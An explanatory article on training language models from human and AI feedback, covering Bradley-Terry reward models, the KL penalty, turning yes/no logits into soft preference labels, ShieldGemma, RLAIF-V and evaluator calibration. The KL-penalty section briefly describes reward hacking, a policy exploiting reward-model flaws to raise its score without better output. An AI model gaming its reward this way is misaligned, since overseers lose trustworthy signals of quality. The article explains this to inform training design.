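# Yes/no logits in place of preference labels: reinforcement learning from AI feedback compared with human feedback

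## How human preference labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains on the second model's scores. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but takes the judgments from another language model. In one version of RLAIF, the judging model answers only yes or no to a question about a text, and the training uses the numerical scores it assigns to the two words. Whether those scores can replace human judgments depends partly on how the procedure uses human judgments and partly on how good those judgments are.

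### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

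| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 148.4 | 0.844 |
| located | 3 | 20.1 | 0.114 |
| a | 2 | 7.4 | 0.042 |

Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. For two tokens, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their logits, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "located", so the probability of "Paris" when only these two tokens are considered is logistic(2) = 0.88, the same as 148.4 / (148.4 + 20.1).

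The model writes by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different responses for people to compare.

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. The model can then continue text fluently, but the continuation may not be a useful answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large pre-trained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

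### The pipeline, step by step

The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more of a numerical reward, and it needs that reward constantly, over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Having people supply it all was impractical, so the researchers trained a network to predict the human choices and used its predictions as the reward. People judged less than 1% of what the system did.

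*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, with labelers picking the best of four responses. The method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), became standard. It begins with a model that can already follow instructions. To make one, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, which are example responses that hired labelers wrote. The language model in training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever assigns probabilities to possible actions (here, possible responses).

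Next, the policy samples two responses to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked four to nine responses at a time to reduce the reading needed for each comparison. Nine ranked responses give 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons.

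The labels then train a reward model, which Anthropic's papers call a preference model. This is usually a language model whose last layer, which produces logits, is replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. OpenAI kept its reward model to 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

Finally the policy trains against the reward model. It writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which limits the size of each update) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy does not receive the raw score, though. For a prompt x and a response y, it receives

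score = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's output, π is the probability under the current policy, π_start is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made some response 20 times as likely as it was at the start. With β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.1 × ln 20, about 0.3, and the response must earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the drift. Averaged over responses, the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the common name "KL penalty".

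The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited set of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that a policy free to drift may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the score without improving the quality the score was meant to measure.

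### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A label says only that A beat B, while the reward model must give A and B a number each. The bridge between them is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = logistic( r(A) − r(B) )

Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. As with logits, only the difference between rewards matters. A reward of 1.2 means that people should usually prefer the response to one that scores 0.4 on the same prompt, not that the response is good.

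Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss between its predictions and the labels. Write μ for the label and P for the predicted probability that A wins:

loss = −[ μ · log P + (1 − μ) · log(1 − P) ]

A hard label has μ = 1 when the person chose A and μ = 0 when the person chose B, so one of the two terms is zero. A soft label has μ between 0 and 1. The 2017 experiments already used one soft value, setting μ to 0.5 when a person called two clips equally good.

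Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A recommends blotting with cold water, and response B recommends scrubbing with hot. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, a gap of 0.8, so the predicted probability P that the labeler prefers A is logistic(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeler chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeler chose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is P − μ, where the label μ is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the slope is −0.31 in the first case and +0.69 in the second. A label that matches the model's prediction therefore widens the gap a little, while one that contradicts it narrows the gap with a gradient more than twice as large.

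If the same pair has a soft label of 0.6, the slope is 0.69 − 0.6 = +0.09, so training narrows the gap even though the label and the model both favor A. The gap would settle at ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, where the predicted probability is exactly 0.6. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the other training examples or a deliberate restraint on the model limit the gap. Soft labels therefore carry information about how far apart two responses are, as well as which is preferred. A single human choice cannot supply the size of that difference, but a language model's probabilities can. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on such labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

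Some methods use preference labels without fitting a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the same penalized objective. Liu and colleagues show that, for the best policy under that objective, the reward equals β times the log-ratio in the penalty, up to a constant. DPO substitutes this scaled log-ratio for r in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels.

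### What human labels cost, and where they are noisy

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor needed three to five seconds per comparison. Comparing text takes far longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 items, each judged by at least three people. The average item is a conversation of about 2,600 characters followed by two responses of about 1,700 characters each, and every annotator also had to write a short justification. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged the science and programming items needed a relevant degree or work experience.

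Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a smaller contract with a labeling vendor costs about $500,000. Buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Specialists cost more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys in October. The rate covers teaching and grading models in general, not preference labels in particular, but the same scarce specialists do both.

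Paid labelers often disagree. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers, whom it had screened and trained, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. If every pair had one right answer and labelers erred independently, that rate would make each label wrong about one time in six. *TaP* (2025), which presents a system for generating preference data, found somewhat higher agreement, near 80% among its human annotators, against 60–75% in earlier work. Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). Some of that agreement comes from filtering, because they calculated kappa after keeping only the three annotations that agreed best on each item and dropping the items where even those three diverged widely.

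The same person can also rate the same material differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that one annotator had given to the same or nearly the same material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, 19.9% of these pairs of scores differed by 15 points or more. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29.2% of the pairs for equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points. The paper reports a higher figure, 35.7%, but that includes pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harm.

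These are ratings of single items, and a person whose scores vary may still choose consistently between two responses side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Their more troubling result is that the inconsistency skews in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but the reward model still learns errors that skew in one direction.

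Some disagreement over labels comes from ambiguous wording or real differences in values rather than from error, according to research that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on. In those cases, a majority vote hides a legitimate minority view. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports less agreement on matters of taste than on matters of fact: when a language model relabeled preference pairs under human guidance, the new labels matched the original human ones on 87% of objective pairs and 77% of subjective ones.

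Reward-model training can allow for some labeling errors. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 0.95, however large the gap between the two responses' scores. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply this gap by a reliability value for each annotator. In the carpet example, an annotator with reliability 1 picks A with probability 0.69, and one with reliability 0.25 picks it with probability 0.55. Neither method corrects a bias that annotators share, because both assume that errors are random deviations from one true ranking.

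### Replacing the person

RLAIF uses the same pipeline, but a language model, the evaluator, evaluates the responses, and its output replaces μ in the loss. Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI paper introduced the name. The evaluator's output can take several forms, including logits for "yes" and "no" that convert into a probability.

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Lambert's 2026 estimate, based on the now-old model GPT-4o, is under one cent per label, less than a hundredth of the human price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The claim about AI labels is consistent with *TaP*, in which language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *TaP* treats that agreement as a sign of reliability, but models that share a bias would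 agree just as often. The claim that human labels have low bias seems too generous, given the skew in the harm ratings.

The evaluator's judgments can train the policy in two ways. In distillation, the evaluator labels a set of response pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then supplies the reward. Lee and colleagues call this "a form of model distillation", which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. In direct scoring, the evaluator scores each response as the policy produces it, without a reward model.

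Distillation needs the evaluator only once per pair (twice, if it sees both orders), and the reward model that then scores responses during training can be small. But the reward model goes stale, because it is trained on responses from the initial policy, and the policy's responses look less and less like those as training changes it. Direct scoring avoids this problem but requires running the evaluator on every response throughout training. Lee and colleagues switched to a smaller evaluator for their direct-scoring experiments to save computing. In direct scoring, the evaluator grades each response on its own, without the Bradley-Terry formula, so the size of the score has to be meaningful, not just the gap between two scores.

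## From yes and no logits to a preference label and a reward model

A yes/no evaluator judges one text at a time, so a preference label requires two judgments and some arithmetic to combine them. An invented example, with invented numbers, shows each step. A user again asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A recommends blotting with cold water, and response B recommends scrubbing with hot water. The evaluator judges each response against a principle, a written statement of what a text should or should not do: "The advice should not risk damaging the user's belongings."

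### Reading the two logits

The evaluator's prompt contains the principle, the user's question and response A. It ends with "Does the response satisfy the principle? Answer Yes or No. Answer:", so the next token should be the verdict. One pass through the network computes all the logits, so the evaluator does not have to write anything. The procedure uses two of them, 4.1 for "Yes" and 2.6 for "No". The difference, 1.5, is the yes/no margin.

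Under the softmax, P(Yes) = e^4.1 / Z and P(No) = e^2.6 / Z, where Z is the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary. The yes probability counts only the two answers:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = e^4.1 / (e^4.1 + e^2.6) = 1 / (1 + e^−(4.1 − 2.6)) = logistic(1.5) = 0.82

Z divides every term, so it cancels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as log P(Yes) − log P(No), where Z also cancels. This margin equals the difference between the yes and no logits, so it can be computed when a provider reports log-probabilities but not logits.

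The calculation has to include the "No" logit, because only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. Gallego (2023) found in *ZYN* that training on the raw "Yes" logit alone soon collapsed.

### Spelling variants and stray probability

"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are usually separate tokens. If an evaluator splits probability among several of them, reading only one distorts the margin between yes and no. Adding up the probabilities of the variants on each side corrects this. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does so with "Yes" and "yes" against "No" and "no".

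Suppose that, for response A, lower-case "yes" has a logit of 3.1 and lower-case "no" has 0.6. To combine the probabilities of the variants of each answer, we add the exponentials of their logits and take the logarithm, which gives ln(e^4.1 + e^3.1) = 4.41 for yes and ln(e^2.6 + e^0.6) = 2.73 for no. The margin rises from 1.5 to about 1.69, and the yes probability rises from 0.82 to 0.84. If the lower-case variant had made up the same share of the probability for yes as for no, the margin would have stayed at 1.5. The rest of the example leaves variants out.

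Some probability also falls on tokens that are neither answer, such as "The" or "It". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) has models choose between investments by producing a single token, and defines a "completeness index" as the share of probability that lands on the permitted answers. In the carpet example, the exponentials for "Yes" and "No" sum to 73.8. If those for all other tokens sum to 8.2, the index is 0.90. If they sum to 7,306, the index is 0.01, and the evaluator would almost always have written something other than "Yes" or "No". The yes probability is 0.82 in both cases because the calculation ignores all other tokens. Anyone using margins should therefore also record the index, and rewrite the prompt if it is low.

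### From two margins to a soft label

For response B the logits are 3.0 and 2.8, which gives a margin of 0.2 and a yes probability of 0.55. The evaluator leans toward yes for both responses, but more strongly for A. Putting the margins in place of the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula gives the soft label:

label for A = logistic(1.5 − 0.2) = logistic(1.3) = 0.79

The evaluator does not require this step, but the result can be read as the probability that A beats B in a random draw. Each response gets a random verdict according to its yes probability, and both verdicts are redrawn whenever they match. A gets the only "Yes" with probability 0.82 × 0.45 = 0.37, and B gets it with probability 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.10. A therefore wins 0.37 / 0.47 = 0.79 of the draws that produce a winner. This fraction equals the result of the step exactly for any two margins.

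Another conversion gives a different label from the same logits. In the older form of the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert also sets out, each item has a positive strength, and A beats B with probability strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)). Subtracting margins is equivalent to using the odds of "Yes" as the strength, 4.48 for A and 1.22 for B. *BRAIn* (2024) instead uses the probability that a response is good, which here gives a label of 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.55) = 0.60. This limits the label for any response against B to 1 / (1 + 0.55) = 0.65, even if the response is certain to be good. The label from subtracting margins can approach 1 if the evaluator is confident enough in the other response.

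The sharpness of the labels is also a choice. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses a judge that picks between responses A and B, and divides the log-odds of its choice by 0.2 to simulate more opinionated preferences. Dividing by 0.2 here would turn the difference of 1.3 into 6.5 and the label of 0.79 into 0.998, without changing the ranking. A reward model that fits the sharper labels produces reward gaps five times as large, which has the same effect on the policy as cutting the penalty strength β to a fifth, so label sharpness and β need to be tuned together.

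*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two ways to get soft labels without logits: asking a judge the same question many times and averaging its answers, or asking it to state a number. Averaging 100 answers would leave a standard error of about 0.04 around a label of 0.79. Logits give the judge's probabilities without sampling error, though those probabilities may not match how often it is right.

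A soft label also depends on the strength of the evaluator's preference, which may be less stable than the ranking. When Buchanan and Foster moved an option to another position or added a clearly worse third option, the models' rankings mostly stayed the same but the strength of preference changed. Judging each response alone removes the order effect, but rewording the question could still change the margins.

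### When principles conflict

A second principle is "The response should be short enough to act on at once." Response A has a long explanation and gets a margin of −0.5, while the shorter response B gets 0.9.

| | First principle | Second principle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Margin of B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Difference | 1.3 | −1.4 | −0.05 |
| Soft label for A | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

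With equal weights, the label drops from 0.79 to 0.49, close to a tie. Giving the first principle two-thirds of the weight raises it to 0.60. A label of 0.49 doesn't show that the principles conflict, because two principles that barely distinguish the responses could produce the same value.

Summing the margins instead of averaging them also changes the label. The effect is small here, since the difference doubles to −0.1 and the label becomes 0.475. But if ten principles each favored A by 1.3, averaging would still give a label of 0.79, while summing to 13 would give a label of almost 1. Summing is reasonable if the ten judgments are independent evidence, but wrong if they are ten wordings of one concern.

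Both rules let a strong result on one principle make up for failure on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two responses, each scored on two properties by its probability of beating a reference response. One scores 0.9 on both properties, and the other scores 0.45 and 0.99. The log-odds sum to 4.39 for each response, so a response that will probably fail on one property ties with one that does well on both.

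They propose multiplying the probabilities instead, by adding their logarithms. If the judgments are independent, the product is the chance that a response is good on both counts, and the balanced response now scores higher, 0.81 to 0.45. For the carpet example, the products are 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.31 for A and 0.55 × 0.71 = 0.39 for B. Using these products as strengths gives A a label of 0.44. Multiplying suits principles that every response must meet, but averaging is better when people would trade one principle off against another.

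### What the reward model converges to

Take the soft label from any of these margins, written m, and train a reward model r on it with the cross-entropy loss. Training stops moving the reward gap only when the predicted probability equals the label:

logistic( r(A) − r(B) ) = logistic( m(A) − m(B) )

The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the quantities inside it must be equal too: r(A) − r(B) = m(A) − m(B). Rearranged, this is r(A) − m(A) = r(B) − m(B), which means that the reward model's score must exceed the margin by the same amount for both responses. If a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt x, that amount is the same for every response y:

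r(x, y) = m(x, y) + C(x)

Scores of 1.5 and 0.2 fit the label of 0.79 perfectly, and so do 11.5 and 10.2, because both pairs differ by 1.3. The result is a limiting case that assumes a reward model flexible enough to reproduce the margins and enough labeled pairs to determine them.

The unknown constant C(x) does not change the best policy for reinforcement learning with the KL penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) · e^(r / β). The constant multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In this idealized case, training on the distilled reward model leads to the same policy as training directly on the margin.

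The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to get only the order of the responses right, which is true for picking the best of several finished answers. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, e^(r / β) turns each reward gap into a ratio of probabilities, so two reward models with the same ranking can train different policies.

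### Margins near certainty

The choice between margins and probabilities matters most when the evaluator is nearly sure.

| Yes probabilities | Difference in probability | Difference in margin | Soft label for the higher response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 and 0.509 | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.990 and 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 | 0.91 |

For the second row, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues calculate how the policy changes when the penalty strength is 1. With log-odds as the reward, the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's becomes ten times what it was in the starting model. The factor is only 1.01 with the logarithm of the probability as the reward, and about the same with the probability itself.

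They consider the factor of ten a flaw because a person would see little difference between two responses that are both almost certainly good, and a learned reward model probably cannot tell them apart reliably. In their experiments, a small PaLM 2 model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness improved more with the transformed reward than with the raw one at every penalty strength. Those reward models were trained on human preference data, but the same mathematics applies to yes/no logits.

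Large margins are harder to dismiss when failures are rare and serious. If the principle forbids giving a dangerous drug dose, a 0.99 probability of compliance means one failure in a hundred, and 0.999 means one in a thousand. That tenfold difference is real only if the evaluator's probabilities are accurate at that extreme.

### What distillation can lose

A distilled reward model loses the absolute level of the judgment because of the constant C(x). If A and B had margins of −3.0 and −4.3, their yes probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.01, but the label would still be 0.79. The evaluator would have rejected both responses, but the reward model would learn only that A is better. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point about Bradley-Terry models in general, noting that a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

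Hard labels also lose the size of the difference. Rounding 0.79 up to 1 trains the reward model as if A always wins. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy trained on such labels with DPO can minimize the loss while giving almost no probability to the preferred responses, if the policy is flexible enough and no response appears in more than one pair. The policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. The setting β slows this drift but does not change the outcome. The paper instead trains the policy's implied reward differences to match those of an explicit reward model, using squared error.

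*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a squared loss to train the reward model itself. The evaluator writes a numerical score for each response, and the reward model learns to reproduce the difference between the two scores. The same loss would work with margins and would have the same ideal solution as soft labels, but it penalizes errors in the size of very large margins much more. If the target difference is 8 and the reward model produces 6, the squared loss is 4, while the cross-entropy is only about 0.0015 above its minimum. The smaller penalty with soft labels is an advantage where very large margins are unreliable.

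In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on hard labels from GPT-4o scored 70.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Training the model to match score differences instead raised this to 72.7%. With Qwen3-14B as the evaluator, the gain was larger, from 71.8% to 75.7%. The size of a preference evidently provides useful information, even when a language model has written it as a number.

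Distillation also loses some of the evaluator's skill. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on RewardBench, 12 points above the model trained on its hard labels. The loss was larger on the hard portion of another test, RM-Bench, where GPT-4o scored 48.2% and the model trained on its labels scored 13.6%. The same small model scored 34.3% when simply prompted to judge, before any distillation. Random guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to training on pairs of unrelated responses, which differ in length, format and style, because a small model can learn those cues instead of the reasons for the judgment. Their full method, which also has the evaluator make minimal corrections to rejected responses, reached 79.5% on RewardBench but only 32.2% on the hard portion of RM-Bench.

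A stronger evaluator does not guarantee a better reward model either. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) reports training reward models on 20,000 preference pairs from two datasets, labeled once by GPT-4 and once by a set of 80 synthesized programs. The models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on RewardBench.

Finally, distillation fixes the principles and their weights in the reward model. The carpet reward model produces one number that combines safety and brevity, so giving brevity less weight would mean recomputing the labels and training again. Training a separate reward model for each principle avoids this. *RLBFF* instead uses a reward model that receives the principle as part of its input.

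### Judging a user's message: ShieldGemma

The judged text need not come from the model being trained. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes Google's moderation models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which judge either a user's message or a chatbot's response against a written policy. For messages, the hate speech policy forbids content that expresses or seeks hate based on attributes such as race or religion. The prompt ends by asking whether the "human question" violates the principle, and the model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The prompt for responses includes the user's message as context and asks about the chatbot's reply. "Yes" means a violation in both cases, so a training reward based on these scores would have to reverse the sign of the margin.

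ShieldGemma computes the probability of a violation as

( P(Yes)^(1/T) + α ) / ( P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α )

With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings for its published results, the formula gives the yes probability from the carpet example. T divides the margin, and a positive α pulls the result toward 0.5, most strongly when little probability falls on either word. With α = 0.01, a yes probability of 0.82 barely moves if "Yes" and "No" together hold all the probability, but drops to about 0.61 if they hold 1% of it, even though the plain margin is the same in both cases.

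This system still relies heavily on human judgment. Google generated most of the training texts with language models, but three people rated each example, and their majority vote became the label. The models learned to produce "Yes" or "No" from 10,500 examples, half user messages and half responses. On Google's own test messages, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model scored 0.894 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, given the same prompts and evaluated using its first-token probabilities, scored 0.847. On responses, ShieldGemma scored 0.817 and GPT-4 scored 0.749. As the paper acknowledges, the test favors ShieldGemma because it, unlike GPT-4, was trained on data resembling the test data.

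GPT-4 also had trouble telling the policies apart, and flagged 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment too. If an evaluator confuses principles in this way, a system that sums their margins would count one fault several times. For an overall verdict, ShieldGemma takes the highest violation probability across all policies. Applied to the carpet example, that rule would compare A's worst margin, −0.5, with B's, 0.2, and give A a label of 0.33.

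A moderation filter checks whether the probability for a single message crosses a threshold, with no second message for comparison, so it needs the absolute probability that Bradley-Terry distillation discards. Google warns that the ShieldGemma models may be overly conservative and advises users to set their own thresholds. A later release, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), covers images.

### Yes/no scores turned into preference pairs: RLAIF-V

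*RLAIF-V* uses yes/no probabilities to reduce hallucination in models that describe images. The policy samples several responses to the same image and prompt. A language model splits each response into simple factual claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The evaluator, which can see the image, assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". A claim is rejected if "no" is more probable, and the response's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

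The sizes of the probabilities no longer matter after this step. Suppose one response has two claims with yes probabilities of 0.49, and another has one claim at 0.01. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second is preferred, even though it contains the only claim the evaluator is nearly sure is false. Adding the margins instead would reverse the order, because the first response would score −0.08 (two margins of −0.04) and the second −4.6. However, counting prevents one badly overconfident probability from dominating a score.

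Yu and colleagues convert the scores into hard preference labels, keeping at most two pairs per prompt and balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. They then train the policy on these pairs with DPO, without a separate reward model. They run this cycle four times, each time with new responses from the latest policy, so the labels keep reflecting the current policy's outputs, unlike labels in a fixed dataset.

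Human reviewers agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs when the evaluator judged responses claim by claim, but with only 66.7% when it gave each response one overall score. This measure is lenient because it counts a pair as correct if the preferred response is at least as good as the other. Training with feedback from a 34-billion-parameter evaluator cut the share of responses with hallucinated objects from 54.5% to 10.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA 1.5. For the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM, which acted as its own evaluator, the share fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

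Yu and colleagues also compared their labels with human feedback on the same prompts. The model trained on human-corrected responses hallucinated objects in 28.5% of its answers, and the one trained on AI labels did so in 10.1%. When the researchers kept the AI-labeled data but replaced the preferred responses with the human-written ones, the second model's rate rose to 25.7%. Most of its advantage apparently came from training on pairs that the policy had written itself, which people could also have labeled.

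*MiniCPM-V* (2024) reports using the method for two released models small enough to run on a phone, again with DPO and without a reward model.

### Systems that train a reward model

Zhou and colleagues used AI judgments to train distilled reward models, then used those models to train a Llama-3-8B policy with reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy's length-corrected win rate against a reference model was 8.9% before reinforcement learning, 14.3% after PPO with the hard-label reward model, and 16.9% with the full method. *FGAIF* (2024) also trains reward models on AI feedback and uses them for reinforcement learning, but it does so for vision-language models. According to Yu and colleagues, its feedback comes from ChatGPT, which splits responses into parts and sorts them by the kind of claim they make.

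*RLBFF* is closer to the carpet example in its use of logits, but its labels come from people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues started from human annotators' written comments on model responses. A language model extracted principles from the comments and labeled each one yes or no for whether the response met it. The researchers kept only principles on which the annotators' comments agreed, which left about 33,000 examples covering 1,414 principles. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" given a prompt, a response and a principle, and used the margin between the two logits as the reward.

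This reward model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. It keeps the level of each judgment, and users can change the principle without retraining. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a slower version that reasons before it answers, again with the margin as the reward. Training with this version raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a chatbot test, from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it to 47.5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the yes/no format, because the Bradley-Terry model scored responses without reasoning and used about a hundredth of the compute.

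## Whether a model's yes probability can be trusted

The calculation that turns margins into labels assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are accurate. If the evaluator is calibrated, about 82% of the texts for which it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.82 will satisfy the principle. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. They sort the judgments into about ten bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share that proved correct, and average the gaps.

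Neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Suppose half of a set of responses are good. An evaluator that gives every response 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. One that gives 0.99 to every good response and 0.98 to every bad one ranks them perfectly but has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.485. Hard preference labels require only the correct order. Soft labels also depend on the size of the differences between margins, and a filter with a fixed threshold depends on the level of the probabilities themselves.

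### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them only pre-trained. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic problems that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

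Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the models had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. To use that option correctly, a model has to judge whether each answer is right on its own, rather than only compare the answers, and a yes/no evaluator has to make the same kind of judgment.

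Asking about one answer at a time worked better. Each prompt contained a question, a proposed answer, and a request to say whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability of "(A)", so it measures the probability of a letter rather than of the word "True". Each question appeared once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option chosen at random. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident and where margins are largest.

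Random wrong options can be easy to reject, so the researchers also had models judge their own answers to problems including trivia, arithmetic and programming. Without worked examples, P(True) was mostly near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the models' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For models of every size, answers written by smaller models were easier to classify. Preference labeling resembles the harder case, because both responses in a pair often come from the same capable policy.

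In a quick test, models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. For a yes/no evaluator, the same correction would cut a margin of 4 to 1.6 and the yes probability from 0.98 to 0.83. The ranking would not change, but the soft label in the carpet example would fall from 0.79 to 0.63. A temperature cannot correct a bias toward "yes", because a margin of zero stays at zero. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

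### Calibration after post-training

More recent measurements are less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They asked about each of the four options in a multiple-choice question separately and recorded P(True).

| Model | ECE, pre-trained | ECE, instruction-tuned |
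|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Only one option in four is correct, so a model that was certain every option was true would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned Gemma 3 4B came close to that. Its pre-trained version had an ECE of 0.02 because it barely distinguished right options from wrong ones. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, was 0.188, and a model that answered 0.25 every time would score 0.1875. The pre-trained Llama 3.1 70B, with a Brier score of 0.099, was both calibrated and informative.

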